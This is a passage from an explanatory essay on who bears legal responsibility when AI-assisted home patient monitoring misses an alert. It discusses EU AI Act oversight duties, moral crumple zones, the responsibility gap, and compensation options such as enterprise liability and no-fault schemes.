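The European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022, which would have made negligence claims easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament want new liability rules, while the centre-right considers the existing AI Act sufficient. Without new rules, a patient has more help in proving that software was defective than in proving that a hospital used it carelessly.

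### Human oversight under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires manufacturers of "high-risk" AI systems to design them so that people can understand their limits, recognise the temptation to trust them too much, override them and stop them. An organisation that uses such a system has to follow the instructions and assign oversight to people with the competence, training, authority and support to do it. It also has to monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months and, if the system appears dangerous, stop using it and inform the manufacturer.

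Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* explains that medical devices containing AI are high-risk if an outside body has to assess them before sale, as is the case for most of them. The device industry wanted the duties for high-risk systems to apply to these devices through medical device law alone. The European Parliament proposed a change along those lines, but the final compromise with the member states left it out. In July 2026 the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed the duties for such devices by a year, to 2 August 2028. High-risk systems that are not part of a regulated product, such as those used in recruitment, have until 2 December 2027.

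A manufacturer that lawfully sold at least one unit of a model before the deadline can keep selling that model without meeting the new duties until it significantly changes the design. The Commission can also set aside requirements that duplicate device law. Taylor Wessing notes a further proposal, from December 2025, to make device law the main framework for medical devices and give the AI Act only a limited role.

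Much monitoring software may not count as AI under the Act, because the definition normally excludes programs that only apply a limit set by a person, such as a weight gain of 2 kg in three days. It does cover a program trained on data from thousands of patients to prioritise alerts.

In the case of the unread Friday alert, the Act would require the hospital to assign suitable people to oversee the program, but it does not specify the hours they must cover. The Act does not entitle the patient to compensation, though a breach could help her case. If the system lacked the logging that the Act requires, a court could presume that the product was defective. If the hospital had assigned nobody to oversee it, her lawyer could use that as evidence of negligence. Until 2028 she would have to rely mainly on device law and the ordinary standard of care, although a weaker duty to support staff's understanding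 of AI already applies.

### Blaming the nearest person, or nobody

Legal rules do not settle who gets the blame. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that after an accident with an automated system, people may blame a person who had little control over it. The title compares the human operator, who takes the blame and so protects the technology's reputation, to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish drew the idea from accidents such as the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island and the crash of Air France flight 447.

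The nurse who closed the woman's alert fits this description quite well. In a service like the invented one with 500 patients, nearly all the alerts she opens are false. Other people chose the limits, the software and the number of staff, but her name is on the closed alert. The Medical Protection Society, which indemnifies doctors, warns that patients may sue clinicians and the NHS by default because product claims against developers are difficult. The society has an interest in spreading the cost, but the weak position of software under English product law supports its point.

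There are good objections to Elish's argument. The nurse had limited control, but she could have phoned. If she never had to answer for closing an alert without checking, patients would lose one of the few protections that depend on human judgement. Her employer, not the nurse, also usually pays any compensation, although she could still lose her job or her registration. It is sensible to judge her by what she could have done with the time, information and authority she had that evening, and to examine separately whether the hospital gave her enough of each.

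In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias described the opposite danger, which he called the "responsibility gap". He argued that we can fairly hold people responsible only for what they can control and foresee. If a machine learns its own behaviour, its makers and users may be unable to do either, so nobody is responsible for what it does. Suppose the vendor and the hospital tested a learning program carefully, and no programmer wrote a rule to ignore the woman, but the program still put her alert at the bottom of the list and the nurse never reached it.

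One reply is that people can foresee that such a program will sometimes be wrong, even if they cannot tell which patient it will fail. They chose to use it, and they can check a sample of the alerts at the bottom of the list. Thompson's point about negligent ignorance applies here too. The philosopher Daniel Tigard argued in 2021 that no such gap exists, because we have several ways of holding people responsible and can adapt them to new technology. The law can also make somebody pay without deciding who deserves blame. Under the EU directive, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable if that behaviour causes harm.

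These replies are convincing for most home monitoring, where someone usually chose a limit, approved an update or set the opening hours. They are less complete for a patient who wants an explanation as well as money. Even if the manufacturer pays her, she will not learn from the payment why the program ranked her last, and perhaps nobody can explain it. That leaves pressure to blame a person, and the nurse is the easiest to identify.

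### Who should pay

The main ways of paying for such harm differ in what they demand of the patient:

| Remedy | Who pays her | What she has to show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence claim, with contracts behind it | The hospital, which may recover the money from the vendor | Carelessness and causation | Many contracts don't clearly cover harm to patients |
| Negligence claim, with insurance behind it | The insurer of whoever is liable | Carelessness and causation | The policy may not mention AI |
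| Enterprise liability | The organisation that runs the service | A failure somewhere in the service, and causation | The organisation pays for faults it could not prevent |
| No-fault compensation | A public or industry fund | An injury that the scheme covers | Less pressure on careless services |

Contracts mainly decide who bears the loss after the patient has been to court. NHS Midlands and Lancashire CSU's *AI in UK Healthcare* warns that procurement contracts are often unclear about harm and about who monitors the software over time, and that the risk then falls on the provider. Companies that build products on another firm's AI model can be unable to pass a loss on to either the model's developer or the customer, a position A&O Shearman's *AI liability* calls the "squeezed middle". For home monitoring, a useful contract would make the vendor pay for failures of its software, keep logs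 and give the hospital access to them. Without the logs, the hospital may be unable to prove that the vendor owes it anything.

Insurance makes it more likely that there is money to compensate the patient. Clyde & Co warn of "silent AI", meaning policies that don't make clear whether they cover losses from AI-assisted decisions. If the hospital's insurer and the vendor's insurer each say the other should pay, the patient could wait years. Insurers could reduce claims by asking who reads a service's alerts at weekends before they agree to cover it.

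Under enterprise liability, the organisation that offers the service would pay for any failure in it, whether the cause was the software, the rota or the nurse. The woman would not have to find out what went wrong on Friday evening before deciding whom to sue. The hospital, which chose the vendor and the opening hours, would then recover the vendor's share. England's non-delegable duty partly achieves this. Enterprise liability seems the best fit for a missed alert, because the hospital can fix more of the possible causes than anyone else. But a small practice would need insurance to carry the risk, and a vendor able to pay its share.

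New Zealand has gone further, with a public accident scheme that compensates people for injuries from treatment, including a failure to treat in time. In return, they generally cannot sue for compensation. The EU directive also leaves room for national schemes, including ones for victims who get nothing because no liable company exists or the company is insolvent. Under a scheme like New Zealand's, the woman would not have to argue over whether the nurse was careless, and staff might be readier to admit mistakes. But the scheme excludes injuries caused wholly or substantially by the patient's existing condition, so assessors would still have to answer the hardest medical question, which is how much of her decline came from the weekend's delay and how much from her heart failure.
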